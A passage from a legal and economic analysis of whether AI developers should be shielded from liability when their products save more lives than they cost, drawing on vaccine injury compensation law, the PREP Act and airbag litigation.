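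Their most important objection to giving credit is that it can remove the incentive to avoid harm. Suppose two routes to the hospital are equally fast, but the crowded one creates 50 of expected harm to pedestrians and the quiet one creates none. If the driver can subtract the patient's gain of 80 from any damages she owes, she pays nothing on either route, so liability gives her no reason to choose the quiet one. The law creates this problem by crediting benefits only to people who injure someone, since a driver who saves the patient and hits nobody receives nothing for it.

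A taxi company given credit for its whole record would be in the same position. If its fleet prevented 100 deaths and caused 10, it would owe no damages, and it would still owe none if it caused 50. Porat and Posner conclude that courts are often right to refuse credit, though they think courts should consider it more seriously. They add that the problem disappears when people pay for the benefit. Someone who opens a park and charges admission weighs the income from visitors against what she owes the neighbors for noise. Whether liability blocks useful products therefore depends partly on how much their makers can charge for the benefits.

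### How much of the benefit must a company capture?

Suppose a driverless taxi fleet would replace driving that kills 100 people a year, and would itself kill 10. If each death is valued at $10 million, the fleet prevents $1 billion of harm a year and causes $100 million, so launching it is clearly worthwhile. If the company is liable for all 10 deaths and ordinary fares just cover its other costs, it will launch only if being safer than human drivers earns it at least an extra $100 million a year, or 10% of the $1 billion benefit.

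The break-even share is simply the number of deaths the product causes divided by the number it prevents. The value placed on a life cancels out, as long as damages match it. If the company captures only 6%, it earns $60 million, owes $100 million, and cancels a launch that would have saved 90 lives a year on balance. The share also depends on the liability rule:

| What the company must pay for | Yearly damages | Share of the benefit it must capture |
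|---|---|---|
| Only the 3 deaths its carelessness caused | $30 million | 3% |
| All 10 deaths | $100 million | 10% |
| All 10 deaths, with awards averaging three times the value of a life | $300 million | 30% |

If carelessness caused three of the ten deaths, the first row is closest to current American law for a company sued in negligence. Negligence law therefore already removes much of the burden that might stop a useful launch. The last row shows why very large punitive awards could matter more than liability itself.

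The arithmetic also weakens the case for shielding the safest products. To cover liability for every death its fleet caused, a developer would need to capture only 1% of the fleet's benefit if the fleet prevented 100 deaths and caused one, but half if it caused 50. Weil's claim that promising AI will attract investment even if developers pay for the harm it causes is therefore most convincing for products with the best safety records, which supporters of a shield also like to cite.

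Taxi companies can capture part of the benefit through car insurance. People who give up their cars stop paying premiums to cover those they might injure, so they can afford higher fares. If insurers would have paid an average of $1 million for each of the 100 deaths, about $100 million in premiums would have gone toward those payments. A fleet that could collect that much more in fares would just break even under full liability. If insurers would have paid only $500,000 per death, the fleet would be $50 million short. Riders will also pay something for their own safety, and premiums cover injuries and damaged cars as well as deaths. But a family that keeps a car for weekends will still pay most of its premium.

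Insurers pay far less than $10 million for most deaths, because policies have limits and careful drivers usually owe nothing. If human drivers had to pay in full for all 100 deaths, replacing them would save $1 billion in insurance, and the fleet would have a $900 million cost advantage after paying for its own 10 deaths. Low liability for human drivers is therefore one reason a safer competitor captures too little of the benefit from the lives it saves. Requiring drivers to carry more insurance would help driverless taxis compete without reducing compensation for people the taxis injure.

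A free chatbot has no such source of income. Suppose it prevents 100 suicides a year and causes 10. Under full liability, its company would again need to capture 10% of the benefit to cover the damages. But users who decide against suicide after a long conversation don't pay for it, and neither do their families. Health insurers may save money on emergency care, but they have no reason to share it with the company. Subscriptions and advertising bring in revenue, but mostly for other uses of the chatbot. If the company captured 1% of the benefit, it would earn $10 million from these conversations and owe $100 million.

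A company in that position would probably keep its profitable chatbot and restrict conversations about suicide, as Miers and Yeh predict. Uncaptured benefits are therefore a stronger argument for limiting liability for chatbots than for driverless taxis, but they are also an argument for paying the company. Under Porat and Posner's second method, the injurer pays in full and then recovers from those who benefited. Billing suicidal users would not work, but the government could pay on their behalf. At $1 million for each suicide prevented, the company would receive $100 million, enough to cover its damages, and would still owe $10 million for each additional death it caused. The government would first need a credible count of suicides prevented, but so would a legislature granting immunity on the same grounds.

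## What happened after the United States shielded vaccine makers?

Childhood vaccines are the best precedent for the argument that AI developers should be immune from lawsuits if AI saves more lives than it takes. Vaccines prevent far more deaths than they cause, lawsuits helped drive manufacturers out of the business, and in 1986 Congress passed a liability shield that is still in force. Whooping cough killed more than 4,000 Americans a year, most of them infants, before routine vaccination and about 12 a year afterwards. Justice Stephen Breyer gave these figures in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), the leading case on the shield. But Congress also set up a fund for the injured, and manufacturers already needed a federal license before they could sell a vaccine.

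### The whooping-cough lawsuits

In the early 1980s most American children received DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). It contained whole killed pertussis bacteria, which often caused fever and occasionally seizures, and some parents blamed the vaccine for lasting brain damage. Most later research found no link between the two, but juries had to decide cases before much of it was done.

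Between 1978 and 1981, DTP makers faced only nine product liability suits. By the mid-1980s they faced more than 200 new ones each year. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew, and when the third, Lederle Laboratories, had production problems in 1984, vaccine ran short. The price of a dose rose from well under a dollar in 1980 to more than $11 in 1986. By then only one company made polio vaccine for the American market and only one made the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine, according to Kim, Demir and colleagues (2023), in *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?*

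Lederle estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, which probably overstates what it would have had to pay. Kim and colleagues report that suits against the three DTP makers reached 73 in 1984, with an average demand of $46.5 million. Those demands total about $3.4 billion, but plaintiffs usually win far less than they ask for, if they win at all. Insurers took the demands seriously anyway, and manufacturers told Congress they had great difficulty getting coverage.

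Some verdicts also went well beyond the question of whether a safer design was feasible. In *Vaccines and Product Liability* (Regulation, 1985), the legal scholar Edmund Kitch described two 1984 verdicts based on the theory that American vaccine policy should have been different. Manufacturers cannot avoid such verdicts by taking more care.

Companies stopped making vaccines partly because of lawsuits, but also because vaccines earned less than other drugs and FDA rules were becoming more expensive to follow. Even Reason's *We Lost the Lyme Vaccine*, a March 2026 opinion piece that defends the shield, notes that the number of manufacturers fell from 26 to 17 between 1967 and 1980, before most of the DTP suits.

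### How the compensation program works

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 sends most vaccine injury claims to a federal program instead of the ordinary courts. For example, a family might file a claim with the program if their baby develops intussusception, a dangerous condition in which one part of the bowel slides into the next, ten days after a rotavirus vaccination.

The parents file a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims. They must go through this process before they can sue the manufacturer for more than $1,000. Medical reviewers at the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which runs the program, study the baby's records, and Justice Department lawyers represent the government.

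The outcome often depends on the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists the injuries associated with each vaccine and how soon they should appear. It lists intussusception within 21 days of a rotavirus vaccination, so the law presumes that the vaccine caused the baby's injury unless the government proves otherwise. If the condition had appeared two months later, the parents would have to prove that the vaccine caused it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), their proof could consist of a medical theory linking the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing. Either way, they do not have to show that the vaccine was defective or its maker careless.

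A special master, a court officer who acts much like a judge, decides the claim without a jury. If the parents win, the program pays for medical care and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. For a death, it pays $250,000. Congress set both amounts in 1986, and inflation has cut their value by about two-thirds. The program never pays punitive damages. It pays the parents' lawyer even if the parents lose, as long as their claim had a reasonable basis. The money comes from an excise tax on vaccines, usually 75 cents a dose.

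Under these terms, Joan Pike, the pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi, would receive $550,000 of her $900,000 claim without having to prove that the company delayed its software fix.

The parents can accept the judgment and give up the right to sue, or reject it and go to court. They can also withdraw the petition and sue if the special master has not decided it within 240 days. In court they can claim that the manufacturer made a faulty batch. A claim over inadequate warnings is harder, because manufacturers only have to warn the doctor and generally have a defense if they followed federal rules. Punitive damages are available only if the manufacturer broke federal rules or did something worse, such as fraud. Few people use these rights. The government reported in its *Bruesewitz* brief that 99.8% of successful claimants had accepted their awards.

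Claimants had filed about 30,100 petitions by August 1, 2026, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). The program had compensated 13,310, dismissed 13,360, and paid out about $5.6 billion, including lawyers' fees. More than 4,300 of the dismissals came in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, as the court disposed of thousands of claims that vaccines had caused autism. Special masters had rejected that link in test cases.

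Recent claimants have done better. Of the petitions filed between 2006 and 2024 that the court has decided, almost three-quarters led to compensation, though most of those awards were settlements in which the government did not accept that the vaccine was to blame. HRSA's figures work out to almost two awards for every million doses distributed, although HRSA gives the rate as one per million in its summary.

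The program is much slower than Congress intended. The Act gives special masters 240 days to decide most cases, but they take two to three years on average. Claimants filed 1,301 petitions in fiscal year 2025, 62% more than ten years earlier, and the law still allows only eight special masters.

### Bruesewitz and the duty to improve a design

Hannah Bruesewitz was about six months old when she received a dose of Lederle's DTP vaccine in April 1992. Her seizures began within 24 hours, and she had more than 100 in the next month. Doctors eventually diagnosed a seizure disorder and developmental delay. Her parents petitioned the program in 1995 and lost. They rejected the judgment and in 2005 sued Wyeth, which had bought Lederle. They argued that Lederle should have designed a safer vaccine.

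Under the Act, a manufacturer is not liable for a vaccine's side effects if they were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and the vaccine came with proper warnings. The parents argued that a side effect is avoidable if a safer design was feasible, which is how some courts read comment k. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for six justices, disagreed. He reasoned that a different vaccine without the harmful ingredient could always have avoided the side effect, so "unavoidable" must mean unavoidable given the existing design. He also noted that the clause mentions manufacture and warnings but not design. The Court therefore held that the Act bars every design-defect claim over a covered vaccine's side effects.

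Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, warned that this left "a regulatory vacuum." The FDA checks whether a vaccine is safe and effective, but not whether its maker could have designed a better one. It considers only the designs that manufacturers submit, and it cannot revoke a license merely because a better design has become feasible. Most childhood vaccines have only one or two makers, so competition gives them little reason to improve their designs. Sotomayor also doubted that lawsuits over vaccine design would cause shortages, since prescription drug makers had faced similar suits for decades without shortages.

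Scalia answered that the Act makes federal agencies responsible for improving vaccines. For example, it requires the Secretary to promote vaccines with fewer and less serious side effects, and manufacturers and doctors to report injuries. Breyer added that most people who sue have already lost in the compensation program, so juries would mainly reconsider claims that experts had rejected.

Sotomayor seems right that none of these measures requires a manufacturer to adopt a safer design. But manufacturers may have other reasons to do so, and the record since 1986 gives some evidence on that.

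### Supply and research after 1986

Production of the vaccines covered by the Act rose significantly, according to Kim and colleagues, who compared it with production of other vaccines between 1980 and 1995. They also studied decisions by Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, to pay for hepatitis B and flu vaccines. Those decisions raised production three to six times as much as the Act did.

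The Act did not bring back many manufacturers. According to Reason, only eight companies made vaccines licensed in the United States by 1996, and five dominate the market today. Shortages have also continued.

Buyers still paid for injuries under the Act, through a tax on each dose. From 1988 to 1992 the tax on DTP was $4.56 a dose, about two-fifths of the 1986 price. But manufacturers could add a known tax to their prices and plan for it much more easily than for lawsuits of unpredictable size. This predictability is probably the main way the Act steadied supply, and it required the compensation fund as well as the immunity.

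The best-known evidence that the shield encouraged research is Amy Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004). She found that three federal policies were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in new clinical trials of vaccines for the diseases they affected, compared with vaccines for other diseases. But only one of the policies was the 1986 program. The other two, a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B and Medicare's 1993 decision to cover flu shots, worked by increasing sales.

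Among the vaccines in the 1986 program, trials increased substantially for pertussis and for diphtheria-tetanus, but not for polio or measles-mumps-rubella. Finkelstein also found no effect on earlier stages of research, as measured by animal studies and patents. Kim and colleagues used the same source of trial data up to 1995 and concluded that vaccine development appeared to respond only to the Medicare policies, apart from some response to the Act in markets with a single manufacturer. So the 2.5-fold figure does not measure the effect of immunity alone, which may have been small.

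A new type of pertussis vaccine, used in Japan since 1981, might also explain the increase in pertussis trials. It gave American companies a design to develop whether or not Congress protected them. A comparison with vaccines for other diseases cannot rule out this explanation.

### Did vaccines become safer?

The new type, called acellular, contains a few purified pieces of the pertussis bacterium instead of whole cells and causes fewer fevers and seizures. The FDA licensed it for older children in 1991 and for infants in 1996, after large trials in Europe. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended it for all childhood doses in 1997, and Wyeth stopped making the old vaccine the following year.

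Manufacturers therefore switched to a safer design while the shield was in force, which counts against Sotomayor's prediction. The switch is only a partial test, because nobody knew until 2011 whether the Act barred design claims, and a company that kept selling the old vaccine could not be sure it was safe from lawsuits. Georgia's highest court had allowed design claims as recently as 2008.

Companies also had a strong commercial reason to switch. The government's recommendations largely determine which vaccines Americans receive, and Finkelstein notes that the government bought at least half of all childhood doses. Once the CDC preferred the acellular vaccine, there was little market for the old one. Regulators and public buyers deserve most of the credit for the switch, and the earlier lawsuits, which had made DTP's side effects notorious, may deserve some. Immunity may have helped by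 keeping companies in the business long enough to develop a replacement.

The switch also had a drawback, because protection from the acellular vaccine fades sooner. Pertussis vaccines are a good example of Scalia's point in *Bruesewitz* that the safest design is not always the best one. A jury looking at one injured child might easily overlook infants who catch whooping cough because a gentler vaccine has worn off in the people around them.

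The first rotavirus vaccine is a clearer test of whether vaccine makers took care once they were shielded from lawsuits. The FDA licensed RotaShield, another Wyeth product, in August 1998, and the compensation program covered it from that October. By July 1999, the government's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System had received 15 reports of intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction, in vaccinated infants. The CDC told doctors to stop using the vaccine, and Wyeth withdrew it that October. Later studies put the risk at roughly one case in 10,000 infants.

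Lawsuits had little to do with this. Regulators found the problem within a year of licensing, and Wyeth could not sell many doses of a vaccine the CDC advised against. The next rotavirus vaccine reached the market in 2006, after a trial in about 70,000 infants, large enough to look for the same side effect. Manufacturers distributed 167 million doses of rotavirus vaccine between 2006 and 2024, and petitions from those years have led to 67 awards.

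The 1986 Act still deserves some credit for the quick withdrawal. *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)* (Rizek, 2025) notes that the Act required the reporting system. But Congress could have passed that oversight measure without granting any immunity.

### A harsher shield for emergencies

Congress gave makers of emergency products much stronger protection in the PREP Act of 2005. The Secretary of Health and Human Services activates it by declaring a public health emergency, and no court can review the declaration. Manufacturers are then immune from all claims, including negligence, except willful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove with clear and convincing evidence. *Tort Immunity Waiver for Vaccine Injuries* (2025) calls such a suit extremely difficult to win. While the declaration lasts, injured people's only other remedy is the Act's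 own compensation scheme, which is much less generous than the childhood program.

| | Childhood vaccine program | PREP Act scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for a claim | Usually three years from the first symptom | One year from vaccination |
| Who decides | A special master | HRSA staff |
| Appeal to a court | Yes | No |
| Lawyers' fees | The program pays | The claimant pays |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
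| Source of money | Tax on each dose | Congressional appropriations |
| Share of decided claims that succeeded | About 50% | Under 2% |

GAO, the audit office of Congress, counted 491 claims in the scheme's first decade, before the pandemic, and 13,333 related to COVID-19. The scheme had not paid any COVID claims by February 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2023). By June 2026 it had decided 7,407, found 109 eligible and paid 60, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Another 6,745 were still awaiting a decision.

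Almost three-quarters of all denials were for missing medical records or a late filing, so the low success rate does not mean that more than 98% of claimants were wrong about what had injured them. Claimants in the childhood program usually have lawyers, who screen out weak cases, so comparing the two success rates does not fairly show which program is more generous. The deadline is harder to defend, because a person whose symptoms appear 13 months after vaccination has lost the right to compensation before knowing about the injury.

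The evidence is mixed on whether emergency vaccines needed such a strong shield. *Long-Term Immunity* (Sternstein, 2023) reports that during the pandemic manufacturers refused to supply poorer countries that could not afford to cover the manufacturers' liability. They agreed to take part in COVAX, an international vaccine-sharing program, after it combined immunity with a no-fault compensation fund. This is good evidence that fear of liability can delay a product that saves lives. But India had no formal immunity for vaccine makers, and it produced more than 100 million COVID vaccine doses a month at its peak.

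Sternstein would give manufacturers immunity for reactions that appear within five years of an emergency vaccination, but would keep them liable for negligence. The immunity would address their most reasonable fear, that a hurried vaccine will have side effects nobody could have found in time, while liability for negligence would preserve their incentive to manufacture carefully. The PREP Act removes most of that incentive, and Sternstein's proposal suggests that this may not have been necessary.

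### The effort to repeal the shield

The vaccine shield now faces its most serious political challenge since 1986. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, has said he wants to change the compensation program. In January 2026 he removed two members of the program's advisory commission, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mike Lee and Rand Paul aim to repeal vaccine maker liability shield* (2026). He has also suggested adding autism to the injury table, or broadening its definitions of two brain conditions so that some people with autism would qualify for compensation.

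The Secretary of Health and Human Services could add autism to the program's table of vaccine injuries by regulation, subject to challenge in court, even though large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism. A listed injury is presumed to have been caused by the vaccine. The program's trust fund has a surplus of just over $4 billion, enough to pay roughly 10,600 more claims at the average award of about $378,000. More than 100,000 American children born each year later receive an autism diagnosis, so adding autism to the table could exhaust a fund that has been solvent for decades.

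In October 2026 Kennedy's department announced a broader plan on vaccine injuries. It includes a new clinic at the National Institutes of Health, a revised monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). Better reporting could reveal another problem like RotaShield's. But the payments could also produce many reports of illnesses that vaccines did not cause, so the value of these reports will depend on how carefully officials investigate them.

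Senators Rand Paul and Mike Lee introduced the End the Vaccine Carveout Act in February 2026, and Representative Paul Gosar introduced a House version. The bill would let people sue vaccine makers without first going through the compensation program, and would remove COVID vaccines from the PREP Act. Paul says the current system limits damages and leaves many people "without real justice." The drug industry's trade group warns that changes to the program could threaten access to vaccines.

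Opponents of the bill often cite LYMErix, a 76% effective vaccine against Lyme disease that the FDA approved in 1998. The compensation program did not cover it because the CDC did not recommend it for routine use in children. In 1999 a Philadelphia law firm filed a class action for 121 people who said the vaccine had harmed them, mostly by causing arthritis. An FDA review in 2001 found no proof that it was dangerous. The manufacturer, SmithKline Beecham, withdrew it in 2002 and settled the next year, paying the lawyers $1 million and their clients nothing.

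Reason blames the lawyers for the loss of LYMErix. The company blamed poor sales, with good reason. The CDC's advisers had given the vaccine only a lukewarm recommendation, it required three doses, and young children could not have it. The lawsuits and the news coverage of them probably hurt sales too by scaring some patients away. LYMErix is therefore reasonable evidence that weak lawsuits can hurt a useful product, but it does not show that the vaccine would have survived if its maker had been immune from lawsuits.

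Even on Reason's account, the best solution might have been to bring LYMErix into the compensation program. Reason supports a similar reform for COVID vaccines, based on a proposal by the vaccine litigator Renée Gentry. The reform would move pending COVID claims into the childhood program, appoint more special masters and raise the limits on compensation. This would give injured people a better remedy while letting manufacturers keep most of their protection.

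### The conditions behind the shield

Vaccine makers stayed nearly as careful under the 1986 Act largely because the FDA and the CDC kept monitoring them. A vaccine's license specifies how the company must make it and what warnings it must carry, and the company ordinarily needs permission to change either. More than 90 FDA regulations cover manufacturing, including the plumbing and ventilation of each factory. *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, an economic analysis of drug regulation, concludes that reducing liability may benefit society where the FDA already regulates safety but may do harm elsewhere. By that reasoning, the vaccine precedent offers little support for shielding chatbot developers, who don't need a license to release their products.

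Regulators also keep looking for injuries after a vaccine goes on sale. Doctors and manufacturers must report them, and the government works with health care organizations to monitor vaccine safety. Without that system, RotaShield might have stayed in use for years, because a doctor who saw one baby with intussusception would have had little reason to suspect the vaccine.

The benefits of vaccines were also well established before Congress acted. Researchers could compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people in trials, and public health officials had counted whooping-cough deaths for decades. The childhood program adds vaccines one at a time, after the CDC recommends each for routine use in children or pregnant women, so a company cannot get protection for a new vaccine just because older ones have saved lives. An equivalent rule for AI would require evidence for each product.

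Finally, injured people could seek compensation without suing the manufacturer. The childhood vaccine program has paid more than 13,000 claims from a small tax on the vaccines, and almost everyone who wins an award accepts it. The PREP Act also provided for compensation, but its program has paid only 90 claims of any kind since it began.

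## How did the law treat airbags that saved many people and killed some?

Airbags, like vaccines, have saved far more people than they have killed, but Congress never protected airbag makers from lawsuits the way it protected vaccine makers. People injured by airbags could sue, and some won. The main legal protection carmakers received was for cars sold without airbags.

### Lives saved and lives lost

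Frontal airbags had saved an estimated 28,244 people and killed 296 by January 1, 2009, according to *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. That is about 95 lives saved for every death. Those killed were 191 children, 92 drivers and 13 adult passengers. NHTSA's *Air Bags* (2017) puts the number of lives saved by 2012 at 39,976.

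The first figure is a statistical estimate based on how much less often people die in similar crashes when they have an airbag. The second comes from investigations of individual crashes. Kindelberger explains that NHTSA's published tables cover only minor and moderate crashes, in which the car's speed changed by no more than 24 mph. Because the tables leave out airbag deaths in more severe crashes, the true toll may be higher, but it would have to be almost a hundred times higher to equal the number of lives saved.

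The balance was much less favorable at first, especially on the passenger side. By November 1996, NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 1,500 drivers and 164 passengers, but that passenger airbags had killed 31 children, or about one child for every five passengers saved. Mudgett, in a law article about the public debate that followed, put the overall toll at one death for every thirty lives saved. The benefits and harms also fell on different groups, since most of the people saved were drivers and most of the dead were children.

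### How early airbags killed

An airbag protects people by filling before they move forward into it, so it inflates in about a quarter of the time it takes to blink. It can kill someone a few inches from the cover by hitting them while it is still bursting out. In September 1995, for example, a passenger airbag in a Toyota Camry killed a five-month-old girl in California, in a crash that changed the car's speed by less than 10 mph. She was properly buckled into a rear-facing seat, which put her head next to the dashboard.

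Of the 191 children, 29 were infants in rear-facing seats. Another 138 were unrestrained or wore their belts incorrectly, and in most of those crashes the driver had braked first, which threw the child toward the dashboard. Short drivers were also at risk because they sat close to the steering wheel.

Federal rules were partly responsible for the deaths. They required airbags to protect people who were not wearing seat belts, and stopping an unbelted adult takes a more forceful bag. This requirement made some sense when the government wrote it, because only 14% of drivers wore seat belts in 1983, according to *Special Crash Investigations*, NHTSA's history of the problem. But the rules did not set an exact force for airbags, and some carmakers chose gentler designs than others.

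### Suits over missing airbags

General Motors sold up to 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s, then stopped, citing a lack of consumer interest. Carmakers also worried that injured drivers would sue them if an airbag failed to inflate in a crash, or caused a crash by inflating when it shouldn't.

These fears probably contributed to the delay, but cost was an obvious reason too. Regulators estimated in 1984 that airbags would add $320 to the price of a car. An earlier rule had let manufacturers choose between airbags and cheaper automatic seat belts, and they planned to use the belts in more than 99% of cars. Liability was also a reason to install airbags, because crash victims began suing carmakers for leaving them out.

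In 1992, Alexis Geier drove her 1987 Honda Accord into a tree and was seriously injured, although she was wearing her seat belt. She sued Honda, arguing that the car should have had a driver's airbag. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against her, holding that federal law preempted her claim.

The decision depended on a 1984 Department of Transportation rule that required automatic protection, such as airbags or automatic belts, in 10% of each company's new cars at first and in all of them three years later. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, found that the department had deliberately chosen to phase in a mix of devices. It wanted time to bring down costs and solve safety problems, including the danger to children sitting too close to an airbag. It also feared a backlash. In the 1970s regulators had encouraged a device that stopped a car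 from starting until its occupants buckled up, and drivers hated it so much that Congress intervened. A jury that held Honda liable for omitting an airbag would in effect have required airbags in every similar car, a requirement the department had decided against.

The federal statute also provided that complying with a safety standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law." Breyer read this as preserving suits in which federal law sets only a minimum, but not suits that conflict with a federal goal. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, saw no conflict. He argued that the department wanted more airbags, and that letting state courts decide whether a 1987 car should have had one would not have interfered with its plans.

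*Geier* is a poor precedent for the net-lives-saved argument. It protected Honda from liability for leaving out a device that saves lives, so it gave carmakers less reason to install one. It also became less important over time because Congress required airbags in passenger cars built after September 1, 1997.

The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed *Geier*'s reasoning in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America* (2011). Thanh Williamson died in a head-on collision in 2002 while wearing a lap belt in the rear aisle seat of a 1993 Mazda minivan. Two family members wearing lap-and-shoulder belts survived. A federal rule had let Mazda install either kind of belt in that seat, so lower courts thought *Geier* barred the family's suit.

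The Supreme Court disagreed, with no dissents. It held that a choice of designs blocks lawsuits only if preserving that choice was a significant goal of the regulation. The department had no safety reason for allowing lap belts in 1989. It thought that requiring the better belts in those seats would cost too much for the benefit. Breyer reasoned that many safety rules reflect such a judgment, and that if this were enough to bar lawsuits, federal agencies could hardly ever set only a minimum standard. If Congress passed a similar statute for AI, a rule that let developers choose among several safety measures would not by itself protect them from a claim that they chose a bad one.

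### Suits by people whom an airbag injured

Airbag makers were never immune from lawsuits over deaths caused by airbags. As in other product cases, courts asked whether the maker had been careless, the design was defective or the warnings were inadequate, and the number of lives saved sometimes affected the answer.

The clearest example is *Connelly v. Hyundai Motor Company* (2003), in which the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided a lawsuit over the death of five-year-old Eduardo Cabrera. Eduardo was riding without a seat belt in the front of his parents' 1995 Hyundai Sonata in New Hampshire. When another car pushed the Sonata into a light pole, he was three to ten inches from the airbag, which struck him under the chin and severed his spinal cord.

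The jury rejected the strict liability claim but found that Hyundai had been negligent in designing or testing the airbag. Hyundai argued that these verdicts contradicted each other. The court disagreed. It said the jury could have decided that the design was worth having on balance "because the system saved many more lives than it took," and also that Hyundai was careless not to develop a gentler one. An expert had testified that the Sonata's inflator was unnecessarily aggressive and that other cars on sale in 1995 had less aggressive designs.

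The jury gave no reasons, so the court was describing what jurors could have thought. They might instead have blamed Hyundai's testing. Even so, the opinion rejects the central inference of the net-lives-saved argument, since under the court's reasoning a device can save more people than it kills while its maker's carelessness still causes avoidable deaths.

Hyundai won its appeal in the First Circuit's *Quintana-Ruiz v. Hyundai Motor Corporation* (2002), where nobody showed that a better design existed. An airbag broke fifteen-year-old Ines Reyes-Quintana's arm and wrist in four places when the Hyundai Accent she was riding in hit another car in Puerto Rico. Her lawyer said the airbag should not have inflated in such a minor collision, and a jury awarded her $400,000. But the only experts on airbag design, both retained by Hyundai, testified that airbags did more good than harm in crashes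 like hers, and that a higher threshold for inflation would have left other people unprotected from serious head and chest injuries.

The appeals court threw out the verdict. It said that asking only whether this passenger would have been better off without an airbag "unfairly stacks the deck," since anyone who sues has already been hurt. The jury should have considered everyone the design protected, including people not wearing seat belts. The case supports Justice Scalia's worry, in *Riegel*, that juries overlook the people who benefit from a product. It also shows that judges can correct this mistake without immunity, although Hyundai had to go through a trial and an appeal first.

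Airbag makers could not always rely on such evidence. In 1998, the First Circuit upheld an injured driver's verdict against Toyota in a dispute over whether the company could have designed its airbag to cause less injury when it inflated. Toyota's expert, a former employee, had testified for the company or its affiliates 36 times in two years, and the court held that the jury could disbelieve him.

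Plaintiffs also commonly sued over warnings. Six-year-old Diana Zhang died in 1993 after her mother's Volvo hit the car in front at low speed. In the resulting case, *Hisrich v. Volvo Cars of North America, Inc.* (2000), both sides agreed that she would have survived if the airbag had not inflated. Volvo's lead designer admitted that the company had not needed to test airbags for children because it "knew it would hurt children and adults" sitting close. Volvo had told parents where to seat children, but its warnings did not mention this danger. The jury found for Volvo, but the Sixth Circuit ordered a new trial because the judge had not let the jury consider whether the warnings were adequate.

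Carmakers gained some protection once the government prescribed the wording of warning labels. Beverly Fisher, who was in her seventies and 5 feet 1 inch tall, fractured her skull when the airbag in her new Ford went off in a low-speed collision. The federal label told drivers not to sit "unnecessarily close" but did not say that short people were at special risk. In *Fisher v. Ford Motor Co.* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that federal law preempted her claim for a differently worded label, because NHTSA feared that extra warnings would distract drivers from its own. Fisher could still argue that the airbag's design was defective and that Ford should have put the same label where she would see it, but a jury rejected both claims.

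### How airbags became less dangerous

NHTSA's investigators confirmed the first death in 1991 and the first death of a child in 1993. The government then took several steps:

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 1991 | First public warning about child seats and airbags |
| May 1995 | Wider permission for on-off switches in new vehicles without a usable back seat |
| November 1996 | More prominent warning labels |
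| March 1997 | A different crash test, which allowed weaker inflation |
| November 1997 | On-off switches for existing cars, if NHTSA approved the owner's request |
| May 2000 | A rule requiring advanced airbags, phased in from the 2003 model year |

Advanced airbags can use sensors to detect a small or badly positioned passenger and then inflate more gently or not at all. By the end of 2008, NHTSA had confirmed no child deaths from airbags in vehicles of model year 2004 or later.

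Most of the drop in airbag deaths came before the 2000 rule applied to any new car. Airbags killed 52 people in 1997 and 24 in 1999, even though more cars had them each year. Deaths fell mostly because parents moved children to the back seat and carmakers made airbags less forceful.

NHTSA gives most of the credit for changing parents' behavior to a public campaign that began in 1996. Carmakers, insurers and others pledged almost $10 million to it. That year, 78% of parents thought it was safe for a young child to ride in front of an airbag, but by 2002 only 18% did. In crash records from three states, the share of children up to age three who rode in front fell from 26% in 1995 to 8% in 2001, and airbag deaths in that age group fell by about two-thirds. Among children aged eight to twelve, the share fell only from 39% to 35%, and airbag deaths fell only slightly.

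NHTSA recorded 0.234 child deaths from passenger airbags per million vehicle-years in 1997 models, but only 0.065 in 1998 models, the first with redesigned bags that inflated less forcefully. Families who bought the 1998 cars probably did not seat their children very differently. The older cars had spent more time on the road before the danger became well known, but that is unlikely to account for a drop of more than 70%. Crash data through 2004 showed no significant change in the risk of death for drivers and for front passengers aged 13 and over. Early airbags had therefore been more forceful than they needed to be, and the child deaths caused by the extra force were not necessary to save adults.

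NHTSA's history does not mention lawsuits, which is unsurprising in an agency's account of its own success. Zhang's estate had sued Volvo by 1995, and carmakers knew that more families would sue. The threat of lawsuits may have encouraged them to pay for the campaign and adopt weaker airbags as soon as the new test allowed it. News coverage gave them the same incentive. Mudgett describes newspapers and magazines full of stories about airbag injuries. The appeals courts' decisions for Zhang's and Eduardo's families came too late to explain the decline.

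Regulation and publicity therefore deserve most of the credit, and lawsuits probably contributed less. The threat of liability had not led Volvo to warn parents of a danger its own designer knew about, or Hyundai to match its competitors' gentler airbags. But regulators were slow too, and had helped cause the problem. Liability did at least compensate Eduardo's family, which no regulation would have done.

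Airbags spread despite the threat of lawsuits. Chrysler made driver airbags standard in all its 1990 cars, although it could have met the federal rule with automatic belts and had no immunity for injuries the airbags might cause.

### Takata

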